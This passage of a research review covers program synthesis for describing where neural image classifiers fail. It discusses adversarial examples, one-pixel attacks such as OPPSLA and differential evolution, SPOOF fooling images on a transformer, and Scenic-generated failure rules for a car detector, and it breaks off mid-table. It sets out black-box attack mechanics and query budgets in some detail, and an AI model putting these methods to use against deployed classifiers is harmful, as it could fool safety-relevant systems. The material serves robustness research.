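# Program synthesis for describing where neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs

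## What a vulnerability description is and how a program search finds one

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a statement of what the program should do. It is mostly used in ordinary software, to complete half-written code or find a faster version of a routine. A smaller line of research applies it to neural networks. Researchers search a space of very short programs or rules for one that picks out the inputs on which a network fails, or the features of an input that cause the failure. They want a result that an engineer can read, such as "the network misses the car when it is closer than nine metres and it is night". An engineer can test, dispute and perhaps act on such a description, which is hard to do with ten thousand failed images.

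Many of these networks are image classifiers. An image classifier is a function F that takes an image x and returns a score for each of m classes. The image is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1 that give the brightness of its pixels. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, has 784 numbers, and a colour photograph has three per pixel. The scores are usually non-negative and add up to 1, so people treat them as probabilities. The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest score. This definition involves only pixel values and class scores, so anyone who wants to describe the classifier's mistakes in terms of wheels, ears or darkness has to supply those concepts separately.

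### Adversarial examples and natural failures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x and a wrong class, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier assign x + r to that class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every network and image they tried, usually one that a person could hardly see. Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes about a sixteenth as large, computed to cause errors, reduced accuracy to 0%.

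They named the altered images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, characterised the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", and the idea has hardly moved since: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from a panda that the network recognises and a near-identical copy that it gets wrong. Formally, let t be the correct class of x. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

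C(x) = t, C(x′) ≠ t and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where ε is the budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. In a targeted attack the middle condition is stricter, and C(x′) must equal one particular wrong class.

The symbol ‖·‖ₚ denotes a measure of the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in wide use. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit on it lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that change, regardless of how much. Turning one pixel of a 100-by-100 greyscale image from black (0) to white (1) gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. Brightening all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 also gives an L2 distance of 1, but the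 L0 distance is 10,000 and the L∞ distance is only 0.01. An L∞ limit of 0.02 therefore permits the brightening but not the white pixel, while an L0 limit of five pixels does the reverse.

Convention partly determines which of these counts as "small". Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) concludes that a single norm is not enough to assess a network's robustness. A description of a network's weakness under one budget may not hold under another.

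A natural failure is an error on an input that nobody has tampered with, such as a classifier finding no car in a dark photograph of one. The condition C(x) = t in the definition above separates natural failures from adversarial examples, but not every author includes it. Carlini and Wagner point out that, for a classifier with 80% accuracy, their easiest attack needs no change on 20% of the images, so natural failures are counted as successful attacks.

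Natural and adversarial failures call for different evidence. Studying natural failures requires a realistic supply of inputs and a count of the errors. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (2019) studies failures of this kind. Its procedure feeds generated road images to a detector, marks each one correct or incorrect, and extracts rules from the marks, without searching for a worst case. Studying adversarial weakness requires an input, a budget and an attack, which is a procedure that looks for a harmful change within the budget. A network might do well on foggy nights and still fail when five pixels change, or the other way round, so a rule about one kind of failure is at best a hint about the other.

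### From a list of failures to a description

An attack run on a thousand images produces up to a thousand adversarial examples. These examples prove that the network is vulnerable, but they don't help much with a new image, and the reader has to work out what the images have in common.

There is some reason to think the failures have something in common. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units and gave them to another with two layers of 100, which got 20.3% of them wrong. Somewhat larger random noise caused it no errors. If each failure were an accident of one training run, the failures should not carry over like this. But a shared weakness may still have no short description in words. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability mainly to the networks' linear behaviour, though that explanation does not separate safe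 images from unsafe ones.

A vulnerability description is a program, rule or formula that sorts inputs by whether a neural network is likely to fail on them. Given an input, or an input together with a proposed change, it returns "match" or "no match", where a match is a prediction that the network will probably fail.

A description's precision is the share of matching inputs on which the network fails. Its recall is the share of the network's failures that it matches. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A list of the known failures has perfect precision but almost zero recall on new images. The description "every image" has perfect recall, but its precision is only the network's overall failure rate.

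A computer can count a description's length, which is the number of conditions in a rule or operations in a program, but only a test on people can show whether readers understand the description well enough to predict where the network will fail. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017) report in their survey *Program Synthesis* that designers commonly use a program's size to approximate its readability, and warn that small size can mislead. The expression `~x & (x + 1)`, a favourite example in the field, has only three operations, but few people would guess from looking at it that it marks the rightmost 0 in a binary number.

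An invented example shows the tradeoff between precision and recall. Suppose a classifier has to report whether a road scene contains a car. An engineer runs it on 1,000 scenes that all contain a car, and it fails on 100. The engineer also knows the distance to the car, the time of day and the weather in each scene. The rule "distance under 9 m and night" matches 50 scenes, and the classifier fails on 40 of them. The rule's precision is 40/50, or 80%, compared with a failure rate of 10% across all scenes. Its recall is 40/100, or 40%. The table adds a looser rule and a stricter one.

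| Rule (invented data) | Scenes matched | Failures among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 300 | 70 | 23% | 70% |
| distance under 9 m and night | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| distance under 9 m and night and rain | 20 | 19 | 95% | 19% |

Each added condition can only shrink the set of matching scenes, so recall falls or stays the same. Precision usually rises, because there is no reason to keep a condition that lowers it. The best rule depends on the task. Someone deciding when to hand control back to a driver may want the loose rule and accept false alarms, while someone looking for the fault's cause would probably start with the strict one.

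The 95% precision is an uncertain estimate. Nineteen failures in twenty scenes is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true precision of about 76% to 99%, which overlaps the range of about 67% to 89% for 40 in 50. A search that tries thousands of rules and reports the best one will also tend to pick a rule that did well on those particular scenes by chance. This can be corrected by measuring precision and recall again on scenes that were not used in the search.

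Adversarial weakness adds two complications. First, Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried, so with a generous budget, "all images are vulnerable" may be a correct but useless description. A useful description has to be more specific, such as which images are vulnerable under a very small budget, or which changes succeed. Second, what counts as a failure depends on the attack. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's own attacks succeeded on 100% of the images. An engineer who had used the older attacks to sort images into vulnerable and safe would have marked nearly all of them safe, and any precision or recall computed from those labels would have been wrong.

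### Searching a space of programs

Someone could write rules like those in the table by hand after studying enough failures. Program synthesis automates this work. In *Lecture Notes*, Le Goues (2020) divides a synthesis problem into what the user wants, which programs are candidates, and how to search among them. For vulnerability descriptions, these are a score, a language and a search method.

The language is usually a domain-specific language, or DSL, a small programming language whose operations suit one task. A grammar defines it, that is, a list of rules for building legal programs. A grammar for the invented road scenes could be this short:

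```
Rule      := Condition | Condition and Rule
Condition := distance < Number | distance >= Number
           | time = day | time = night
           | weather = dry | weather = rain
```

This grammar can produce every rule in the table, along with many bad ones. With 20 possible conditions, there are 190 ways to choose two, 1,140 ways to choose three and 4,845 ways to choose four. The number of possible rules grows far faster in richer languages, so designers keep their languages small.

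The choice of grammar limits what the search can find. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, gives the example of searching for a function of two numbers x and y whose value stays the same when x and y are swapped and is never less than x. No program meets both conditions if the grammar allows only sums of x, y and constants, but "if x ≥ y then x, else y" meets them if the grammar allows "if … then … else" with comparisons. Similarly, a grammar with no term for fog will never yield a rule about fog, even if fog causes every failure. The search will return the best rule it can build from the other terms, and that rule may look reasonable.

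The second ingredient is a way to judge candidates. Classical synthesis starts from a specification that a program either meets or does not. Hardly any short rule separates a network's failures from its successes perfectly, so a graded score makes more sense here. A simple score is the number of scenes that a rule gets wrong, counting both false alarms and missed failures, where lower is better. "Distance under 9 m and night" has 10 false alarms and 60 misses, for a score of 70. Adding "rain" leaves 1 false alarm and 81 misses, for a score of 82, so the shorter rule wins. But if the engineer counts each false alarm three times, the scores become 90 and 84, and the longer rule wins. This weight sets the trade-off between precision and recall. Somebody chooses it before the search begins, and a reader of the resulting rule ought to know it. Many scores also add a penalty for each extra condition,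 to keep rules short.

The most direct search method is enumeration, which tries all programs of size one, then all of size two, and so on. In an example from Alur and colleagues, the task is to find a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and a separate checker tests candidates on all possible inputs. The search first submits x, and the checker returns a counterexample, x = 0 and y = 1. The next candidate, y, fails on x = 1 and y = 0. The constant 1 fails when both numbers are 0, and x + y fails when both are 1. The fifth candidate, "if x ≤ y then y, else x", is correct. The search built about 200 expressions but sent only these five to the checker, because it first tested each one on the counterexamples it had already collected. It stored only about 80 of the 200, because when two expressions gave the same values on all the examples so far, it kept only one.

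Dropping duplicates is harmless when only a program's output matters, but less so when the program serves as a description. If "night" and "street lamps on" match exactly the same scenes, they get the same score, and the search may keep whichever it found first, even though a reader could draw quite different conclusions from each.

A checker is also hard to build for neural networks. Carlini and Wagner observed in 2016 that proving a network robust was substantially harder than attacking it, and that all attempts at proof had needed approximations. A search for vulnerability descriptions can work from a sample of inputs instead, but it then risks the overfitting described above. Ordinary program synthesis has the same problem. Gulwani and colleagues discuss FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel that infers a text-editing program from examples. Millions of programs in its language may fit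 the single example of turning "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", but most of them do not do what the user had in mind.

A sketch narrows the space in a different way, by giving the synthesiser a partly written program and leaving it only the gaps to fill. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2013) gives a minimal example in which the line `y = x * ??` must make y equal x + x for every input. The synthesiser replaces `??` with 2. On a much larger problem, a sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the system worked out more than 1,024 unknown 32-bit constants after examining only 600 candidates. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau et al., 2006) introduced the SKETCH language to let programmers supply the strategy and leave the details to the machine.

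For road scenes, a sketch might read `distance < ?? and time = ??`. The search fills in the missing values, so the result has a familiar form that is easier to read. But whoever wrote the sketch has already decided that distance and time of day are what matter, and the search will describe the vulnerability poorly if it depends on something else.

When the space is too large to enumerate and nobody knows what shape the answer should have, a stochastic search is the usual resort. It starts from a random program and repeatedly proposes a random edit, for instance replacing one condition with another. If the edit lowers the cost, the search accepts it. If the edit raises the cost, the search accepts it anyway with some probability, which shrinks as the damage grows. In the version that Alur and colleagues use, known as the Metropolis-Hastings rule, the probability of moving from program e to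 the edited program e′ is

α(e → e′) = min(1, exp(−β · [C(e′) − C(e)])).

Here C(e) is the cost of program e (not the classifier's answer from earlier), and β is a positive constant that sets how strict the search is. The formula holds when an edit and its reversal are equally likely to be proposed. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) gives a general form that corrects for cases where they are not.

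In the invented scenes, with false alarms and misses counting equally, the current rule, "distance under 9 m and night", has a penalty of 70. A proposed edit swaps "night" for "rain", and suppose this raises the penalty to 75. With β = 0.5, the default in Alur and colleagues' solver, the search accepts the worse rule with probability exp(−2.5), or about 8%. With β = 0.1, the probability is about 61%. The search always accepts the opposite swap, from 75 to 70. It sometimes accepts worse rules because otherwise it would stop at the first rule that no single edit can improve, even if a much better one is two edits away.

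This method needs a score that changes gradually. Schkufza and colleagues applied it to machine code, looking for faster programs equivalent to a given one. They counted how many bits of the output were wrong, so that programs that were almost right scored better than hopeless ones. A verdict of "equivalent" or "not equivalent" would have given the search no guidance. For one routine from a cryptography library, the result was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the output of a standard compiler at full optimisation. The drawback is that a stochastic search can miss an answer that exists, whereas exhaustive enumeration up to a given size will find an answer if there is one within that size.

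Readable descriptions are short, which tends to favour enumeration. In Alur and colleagues' tests, enumeration beat stochastic search on all but two benchmarks, although the programs were small and both solvers were prototypes. The choice of search also depends on how long each candidate takes to check. Once an engineer has marked 1,000 scenes as failures or successes, checking a rule against the marks takes almost no time, so it is easy to try every rule of up to four conditions. A program that carries out attacks takes longer to score because it must be run against the network on many images, with many queries for each. A sketch helps in that case, as does a search that mostly tries programs similar to those that already work fairly well.

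### What a description can refer to

All of these methods need a vocabulary. The examples so far have used words like "night" without explaining where they come from, but their source greatly affects how useful a description is.

Conditions on pixels are exact and need no labelling, since every image has pixels. OPPSLA, the synthesiser Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023) present in *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, works with pixels, filling in a sketch to produce programs that choose which one to change. But a person who reads a condition such as "the pixel in row 12, column 40 is brighter than 0.7" gets no hint of why the network fails.

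Anyone can understand a rule written in terms of named features of the scene, such as distance, weather or the colour of a car, but someone or something must supply the values of those features. A simulator already has them because it built the scene from them, and a language such as Scenic, which describes random road scenes for a simulator to draw, makes the list of features explicit. People or another model must label ordinary photographs, and mistakes in the labels become mistakes in the rule. Named features are also a poor fit for adversarial examples in the strict sense. Two images that differ by an invisible change have the same weather and the same car, so a rule about the scene cannot distinguish the image that fools the network from the one that does not.

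A vulnerability description can refer to features inside the network, which are the intermediate values computed between the pixels and the class scores. An adversarial change that leaves the scene alone must alter some of these values to change the answer. A condition such as "unit 31 in the last hidden layer exceeds 2.4" is as easy to compute as a condition on pixels, and DefEnSyn, a repair method, even inserts short programs between layers to correct such values. It is harder to find out what unit 31 represents. A common approach is to collect the images that excite a unit most and see what they share. Szegedy and colleagues did this for single units and then for random mixtures of units, and the images for the mixtures looked just as coherent. A coherent set of images is therefore weak evidence for the name someone gives a unit, though the result does not show that single units are meaningless.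 A rule built from such names is readable only to the extent that the names are accurate.

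## Attack experiments: short programs that choose which pixel to change

Some attack programs are written in terms of individual pixels, the simplest vocabulary available. They grew out of the one-pixel attack, in which an attacker may change one pixel of an image to any colour (an L0 budget of one pixel). The attacks in this section are black-box, meaning the attacker sees the network's output scores but nothing inside it. Each image the attacker submits is one query.

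### A new search for every image

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, treated the attack as a search for five numbers: the pixel's row, its column, and its new red, green and blue values. They tested it mainly on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels square, so there are 1,024 positions to choose from and about 16.8 million colours for each, or about 17 billion possible changes per image.

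They searched this space with differential evolution, which makes new candidates by combining existing ones. The search starts with a population of 400 random changes. In every generation it makes 400 more, each by adding half the difference between two existing candidates to a third. If the red values of the three are 200, 100 and 90, the new red value is 90 + 0.5 × (200 − 100) = 140. The search compares each new candidate with only one old one, which keeps the population varied, and replaces the old one if the new one makes the network give the wrong class a higher score. It stops once the wrong class scores over 50%, or after 100 generations, which take about 40,000 queries.

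The table gives the share of images on which the attack succeeded. AllConv (All Convolutional Network), NiN (Network in Network) and VGG16 are image classifiers of the period. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Kaggle CIFAR-10 | Original CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Average queries per adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7% | 22.6% | – | 16,000 |
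| NiN | 72.9% | 35.2% | – | 12,400 |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 31.4% | – | 20,000 |
| AlexNet | – | – | 16.0% | 25,600 |

The paper's abstract leads with the Kaggle figures, but these overstate the attack's success. Kaggle's version of the test set includes rotated and blurred photographs and some with stray bad pixels. Su and colleagues also counted any change in the network's answer, even if the original answer was wrong, so some of these successes are not adversarial examples in the sense used here. On the original test set they used only images that the networks had classified correctly, and the attack succeeded on 23% to 35% of them. The query counts probably also make the attack look more efficient than it was. For each Kaggle photograph they ran nine targeted attacks, one per wrong class, and counted a success if any of the nine worked. The ImageNet trial was small, with 150 photographs and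 a 2012 network that classified only 57% of natural images correctly.

The results give some clues about where the networks are weak. On average, the attack moved the pixel's colour values by 123 to 158 on a scale of 0 to 255, so successful changes tend to be large. With as many queries as differential evolution, random guessing fooled AllConv on 49.7% of the Kaggle images and NiN on 41.7%, but VGG16 on only 15.6%, so vulnerable pixels must be fairly common, at least for the first two networks. The errors also depend on the classes. The attack easily makes the networks classify cats as dogs, but hardly ever as automobiles. On the original test set, it often makes them classify ships as airplanes, but rarely airplanes as ships.

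Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples by small changes to many pixels that add up to a large effect. Su and colleagues argued that this accumulation might not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive, because a large change to a single pixel can have the same effect.

But they found these patterns by studying the results afterwards. The attack itself uses more than 12,000 queries to find one pixel to change in one image, then starts over on the next.

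### One program for many images

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen designed OPPSLA to reuse what it learns from training images when it attacks new ones. They note that in many practical settings an attacker can make only a few thousand queries. OPPSLA takes a classifier and a set of training images and synthesises an attack program that determines which pixel changes to try and in what order. They supply a sketch of the program, and OPPSLA fills its gaps with conditions on the image's pixels and the classifier's output. These conditions are typed expressions, so each part has a type, such as a number or a true-or-false value, and the search combines only parts with compatible types.

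An invented example shows how such a program could save queries. Suppose the attacker tries only the eight most extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either 0 or 255. A CIFAR-10 image then has 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 possible changes, which is still more than a few thousand. The program keeps them in a queue that starts at the centre of the image and works outwards, with all eight colours for each pixel, black first. The sketch has two gaps:

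```
take the next change from the queue and submit the altered image
if the network errs: stop
if ??1: try the same colour on the adjacent pixels next
if ??2: move this pixel's other colours to the end of the queue
repeat
```

Suppose the synthesiser fills `??1` with "the score of the correct class is more than 0.05 below its original value", a condition on the classifier's output, and `??2` with "the original pixel was brighter than 0.8", a condition on the image. The attacker runs the finished program on a photograph of a cat, which the network scores at 0.62 for cat and 0.30 for dog.

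| Query | Pixel painted black | Original brightness | New cat score | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | row 16, column 16 | 0.9 | 0.60 | moves the pixel's other seven colours to the end |
| 2 | row 15, column 16 | 0.4 | 0.54 | puts black on the adjacent pixels next |
| 3 | row 14, column 16 | 0.5 | 0.59 | continues |
| 4 | row 15, column 15 | 0.3 | 0.61 | continues |
| 5 | row 15, column 17 | 0.4 | 0.41 | stops, since dog now scores 0.50 |

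The pixel that worked was seventh in the original queue. Without the two conditions, the attacker would have tried eight colours on each of the six pixels before it and reached the successful change at query 49, assuming none of those earlier changes worked.

On a different photograph, the same program could need more queries than the plain queue. If the only successful change is to paint the bright centre pixel red, the plain queue finds it within eight queries, while the program may not try it for thousands. Programs therefore have to be tested on a whole set of training images. OPPSLA uses a stochastic search, related to the Metropolis-Hastings method, to look for conditions that keep the number of queries low. In the invented example, it might change 0.05 to 0.02, rerun the program on the training images and compare the average number of queries.

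A program that only reorders a fixed list of 8,192 changes will eventually find one that fools the network if the list contains one. Its conditions therefore affect the success rate only when the attacker runs out of queries first, but they can greatly change the number of queries needed. When K of the N possible changes work, trying them in random order takes (N + 1)/(K + 1) queries on average. With ten successful changes among 8,192, that is about 745 queries, so a program that needs 75 must contain information about where to look.

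Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen ran OPPSLA against several deep networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It matched or beat the success rates of existing attacks, often with roughly a tenth of the queries. A tenth of Su and colleagues' averages would be about 1,200 to 2,600 queries, within the few thousand that a realistic attacker has. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) names VGG-16 and ResNet18 as networks that OPPSLA attacked, but reports only a threefold reduction in queries compared with differential evolution. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen's figure is safer to use.

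Synthesis also uses queries, because the search scores each candidate program by running the classifier on the training images. If synthesis used two million queries and the finished program saved 9,000 per image, the attacker would save queries overall from the 223rd image onwards. Someone who wants to alter a single photograph would need fewer queries with differential evolution.

OPPSLA also has an extension for attacks on several pixels, which tries to change as few as possible. With eight colours, there are about 33.5 million ways to change two pixels of a CIFAR-10 image and 91 billion ways to change three. Attacks that can change more pixels also succeed more often. When Su and colleagues allowed three pixels instead of one, their success rate against AllConv on the Kaggle images rose from 68.7% to 86.5%. They also quote 98% against NiN for an earlier attack that changed about 33 pixels.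 With so many options, a failed search is poor evidence that an image is safe. *Neural Network Robustness Verification of Few-Pixel Attacks* (Shapira, 2025) addresses the harder problem of proving that an image is safe.

Drachsler-Cohen's group had used attack programs before OPPSLA. Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* lists a 2022 master's thesis by Itai Mesery, *Imperceptible Multi-Patch Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Programs*, which Drachsler-Cohen supervised. A patch is a small block of pixels, so these attacks can change more than one pixel, and "imperceptible" means that people should not notice the changes.

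### Reading the conditions

An attack program does not necessarily describe a vulnerability. OPPSLA's search minimises queries, and a program can be very good at that without explaining anything. Yuviler (2026), in *Reliability of Learning Models through Program Synthesis*, does present the attack work as a way to "expose" vulnerabilities in classifiers, and Yuviler's personal web page lists a deeper understanding of those vulnerabilities as an aim of the research.

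The invented program's second condition, which puts off the other colours of bright pixels, is easy to misinterpret because it could save queries for three different reasons. The network may pay little attention to bright parts of the image. The saving may instead come from the order of the colours, since the program reaches this condition only after painting the pixel black and failing. Black is the largest possible change to a white pixel, so if it fails, milder colours may rarely work either. Or the threshold of 0.8 may have happened to suit the training images. The saving in queries would be the same in all three cases, so the search does not favour the program with the most natural interpretation.

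Despite this objection, the programs still have some value as descriptions. A program can beat a random order only if it tends to put successful changes near the front. An engineer can measure that tendency by counting the first ten changes the program tries on each new image as its matches. The program's precision is the share of those changes that fool the network, which the engineer can compare with the share among ten random changes. The program describes changes to an image rather than sorting images into vulnerable and safe ones, because it proposes changes for every image it receives.

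A further check would be to replace every synthesised condition with "never" and count the queries again. Any saving that remains comes from the sketch and its starting order, which people wrote. In the example, a person decided to start at the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject, so the plain queue might do quite well. Differential evolution is also a fairly weak baseline. Morshed and colleagues cite RISOPA, a method without a synthesised program, as 57 times faster, although it needs partial access to the network and the figure is for running time, not queries.

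Studies of the pixels themselves show more clearly where images are fragile. Morshed and colleagues report that successful one-pixel attacks often hit regions of high saliency, which strongly influence the network's answer, such as edges and object boundaries. In an attack on a breast cancer classifier that they summarise, changing one pixel could lower the classifier's confidence in cancer from 0.96 to 0.10. Making healthy tissue look cancerous was harder. The successful pixels were commonly yellow, white or black, which are all among the eight extreme colours. This fits the large colour changes that Su and colleagues measured.

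*Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier* (2021) compares successful and unsuccessful attacks on images of breast cancer tissue. If most successful attacks use a yellow pixel, that could be because the search tries yellow very often. Telling whether yellow works better than blue requires counting the failures too. A rule such as "a yellow pixel near the edge of a cell", if it held up, would mean more to a pathologist than a threshold on a score. But a person would have written that rule after looking at the data, and program synthesis is supposed to automate that work.

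### What it means when a program transfers

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen found that OPPSLA's programs also work on classifiers other than the one they were synthesised for. Morshed and colleagues mention transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet18. An attacker can therefore make the two million queries on a private copy of a similar network, then attack the real target with few queries. But if a program works equally well on another network, it may not describe a weakness particular to the first.

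Classifiers may share weaknesses because they learned from the same photographs. For example, they may all rely on the centre of the image or tend to confuse cats with dogs. Su and colleagues' results partly support this, since cats and dogs were a vulnerable pair across their networks. But on the Kaggle images, NiN was easy to fool with altered ships, while it was hard to make it classify other things as ships. The other networks did not share this imbalance. Since the photographs were from the same collection, the weakness probably came from the network.

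An attack program may also transfer to a second network just because it searches well, which seems to be the most neglected explanation. When Szegedy and colleagues moved adversarial examples between networks, the images were fixed in advance, so their success on a second network was evidence of a shared weakness. A transferred program still queries the second network after every change, and its conditions can use the new scores. A rule such as "if changing this pixel greatly lowers the correct class's score, try a neighboring pixel" should help on almost any classifier whose scores vary smoothly. Successful transfer of programs is therefore weaker evidence of a shared vulnerability than successful transfer of images.

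Query counts can show how much of a program is specific to one network. Suppose the plain queue needs 750 queries on ResNet18, a program synthesised for ResNet18 needs 80, and one synthesised for VGG-16 needs 100. The VGG-16 program then saves 650 queries, 97% of the 670 saved by the ResNet18 program, so almost nothing in either program would be specific to ResNet18. The programs could still be exploiting features of the training photographs, which one could test by running both on a network trained on quite different photographs. The programs would depend on the original photographs if most of the saving disappeared, and would mostly be general search strategies if it remained.

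### Transformers and other recent tests

Nearly all the evidence on one-pixel attacks comes from convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies from 2017 to February 2026 and found hardly any work on transformers, the other main design for image classifiers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the start. They rightly draw no conclusion about whether transformers are safer or more vulnerable. Many of the studies also used small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10, where one pixel is a larger part of the picture.

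When an attacker can change more than one pixel, undefended networks still do very badly on natural photographs. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, measured this as the baseline for their repair method. ResNet-18 classified about 71% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 10.7% under Pixle and 6.6% under Sparse-RS, two black-box attacks with L0 budgets. ResNet-18 is, however, an older convolutional network.

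The closest recent test on a transformer is *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025). SPOOF starts with a black image and a target class, such as "fountain". It picks a random pixel, sets one of its three colour channels to a random value, and submits the result to the network. It keeps the change if the target's score goes up and undoes it otherwise. It repeats this 50,000 times. Gupta and colleagues ran SPOOF for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on AlexNet and ResNet-50, which are convolutional, and on ViT-B/16, a transformer from 2021.

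| Network | Classes reached | Median target score | Mean target score | Pixels changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.1% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.0% | 98.0% | 79.5% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 3.62% |

The transformer was the easiest to fool. Its median score for the target class reached 95% after 13,700 queries. The convolutional networks were almost as easy to fool by median score, but their means were about twenty points lower, so SPOOF must have done poorly on a sizeable minority of classes. The starting image also mattered. SPOOF was slower from a white canvas and did worst from random noise, where ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool.

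These results show unjustified confidence on meaningless images, which is a different fault from misclassifying a photograph. The images are not adversarial examples, because a black canvas has no correct class that the network could have recognised. SPOOF also changes far more than one pixel, since 1.25% to 3.62% of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image is about 600 to 1,800 pixels. Its results therefore don't show whether a one-pixel attack would work on a transformer.

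SPOOF is in effect a hand-written attack program with a single condition, "the target's score went up". Nobody synthesised that condition for any network, yet it works on three quite different ones. This makes it more plausible that some conditions in a transferable program are also general search tactics, although SPOOF's 50,000 queries are far more than OPPSLA's intended attacker could make.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to remove the weakness by giving each network a 1,001st class for fooling images and training it on 10,000 of them. With its query limit raised to 150,000, SPOOF still produced fooling images for 92.6% of the classes on AlexNet, 94.2% on ResNet-50 and all of them on ViT-B/16. The retraining was mild, since it changed only the final layer and not the features that feed into it.

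## Simulator experiments: rules that say in which scenes a detector fails

Rules about whole scenes are easier to read than attack programs, which refer to pixels, and a driving simulator already holds the features such rules need. Several groups have run networks on simulated images and searched for rules that connect the networks' natural failures with a scene's settings, such as the time of day and the position of each car.

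### Scenes written as programs

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a domain-specific language for road scenes and similar arrangements of objects. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, so each run can produce a different one. Here is an invented example in the 2018 version of the language:

```
param time = (18*60, 24*60)
ego = Car
other = Car offset by (-4, 4) @ (5, 30),
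    facing (-15, 15) deg relative to roadDirection
require (distance to other) >= 8
```

Two numbers in brackets stand for a value drawn uniformly at random from the range between them. The first line draws a time between 18:00 and midnight, in minutes. The second puts a car at a random point on a road, facing in the direction of traffic. The name `ego` marks it as the car with the camera. The next two lines place another car 5 to 30 m ahead and up to 4 m to either side, turned up to 15 degrees from the road's direction.

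The last line rejects scenes where the cars are too close. If a run puts the other car 6 m ahead and 3 m to the side, the distance is √(6² + 3²), or about 6.7 m, so Scenic discards the scene and samples another. If the other car is 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side, Scenic keeps the scene. By default, Scenic also rejects scenes where objects overlap or an object is outside the ego car's view.

An engineer can add a failure rule such as "distance under 9 m" to a program in this language with one `require` line, so that the program generates only scenes that match the rule. The engineer can then measure the rule's precision on as many new scenes as there is time to simulate. Fremont and colleagues did this kind of narrowing by hand. They wrote a program for the scene in one image that a detector got wrong, then varied some features while fixing others until they found the cause.

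### From failed images to a longer program

Kim, Gopinath, Pasareanu and Seshia automated the narrowing in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (2019). They tested SqueezeDet, a convolutional network that draws boxes around the cars in an image, on scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA-V). For each of four kinds of scene, they followed the same steps:

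1. Write a Scenic program for the scene and sample 950 scenes for learning and 950 for testing.
2. Render the scenes in GTA-V and run the detector on the images.
3. Label each image "correct" or "incorrect".
4. Learn rules that predict the label from the features of the scene.
5. Write the best rule back into the program.
6. Generate 500 new images from the longer program and count the failures.

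The features were the weather (14 kinds), the time, and each car's model (14 models), colour, heading and position. Kim and colleagues added a few features calculated from these, such as the distance from the camera.

The labels need care, because a detector can be partly right. A box counts as right if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the area that the two cover together. Let TP be the number of cars the detector found, FP the number of false or duplicate boxes, and FN the number of cars it missed. The F1 score of an image is then

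F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN),

and the image is "correct" if F1 is above 0.8. In a scene with one car, a single stray box lowers F1 to 2/3, so the image counts as a failure even though the detector found the car. In a scene with four cars, a detector that misses one and makes no other mistake scores 6/7, or 0.86, and passes. "Incorrect" is therefore a broader category than "missed a car" in some scenes and a narrower one in others.

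Kim and colleagues compared two ways of learning rules. A decision tree splits the training scenes in two using the condition that best separates failures from successes, then splits each part again. The conditions along each path from the top of the tree to the bottom form a rule. The anchors method starts from a single scene and looks for a few of its features such that nearly all similar scenes with those features get the same label.

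Finding an anchor takes many labels, and rendering an image for each would be slow. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict the label from the features, and applied the anchors method to the forest. Each anchor is a rule about the forest's predictions, and only the 500 new images test whether it holds for the detector itself.

The table gives the best failure rule for each kind of scene. "Before" is the failure rate under the original program and "after" is the rate on the new images.

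| Scene | Failure rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car sticks out from a traffic island | x coordinate at most −200.76, distance at most 8.84 m, model Pranger | 34.7% | 87.2% |
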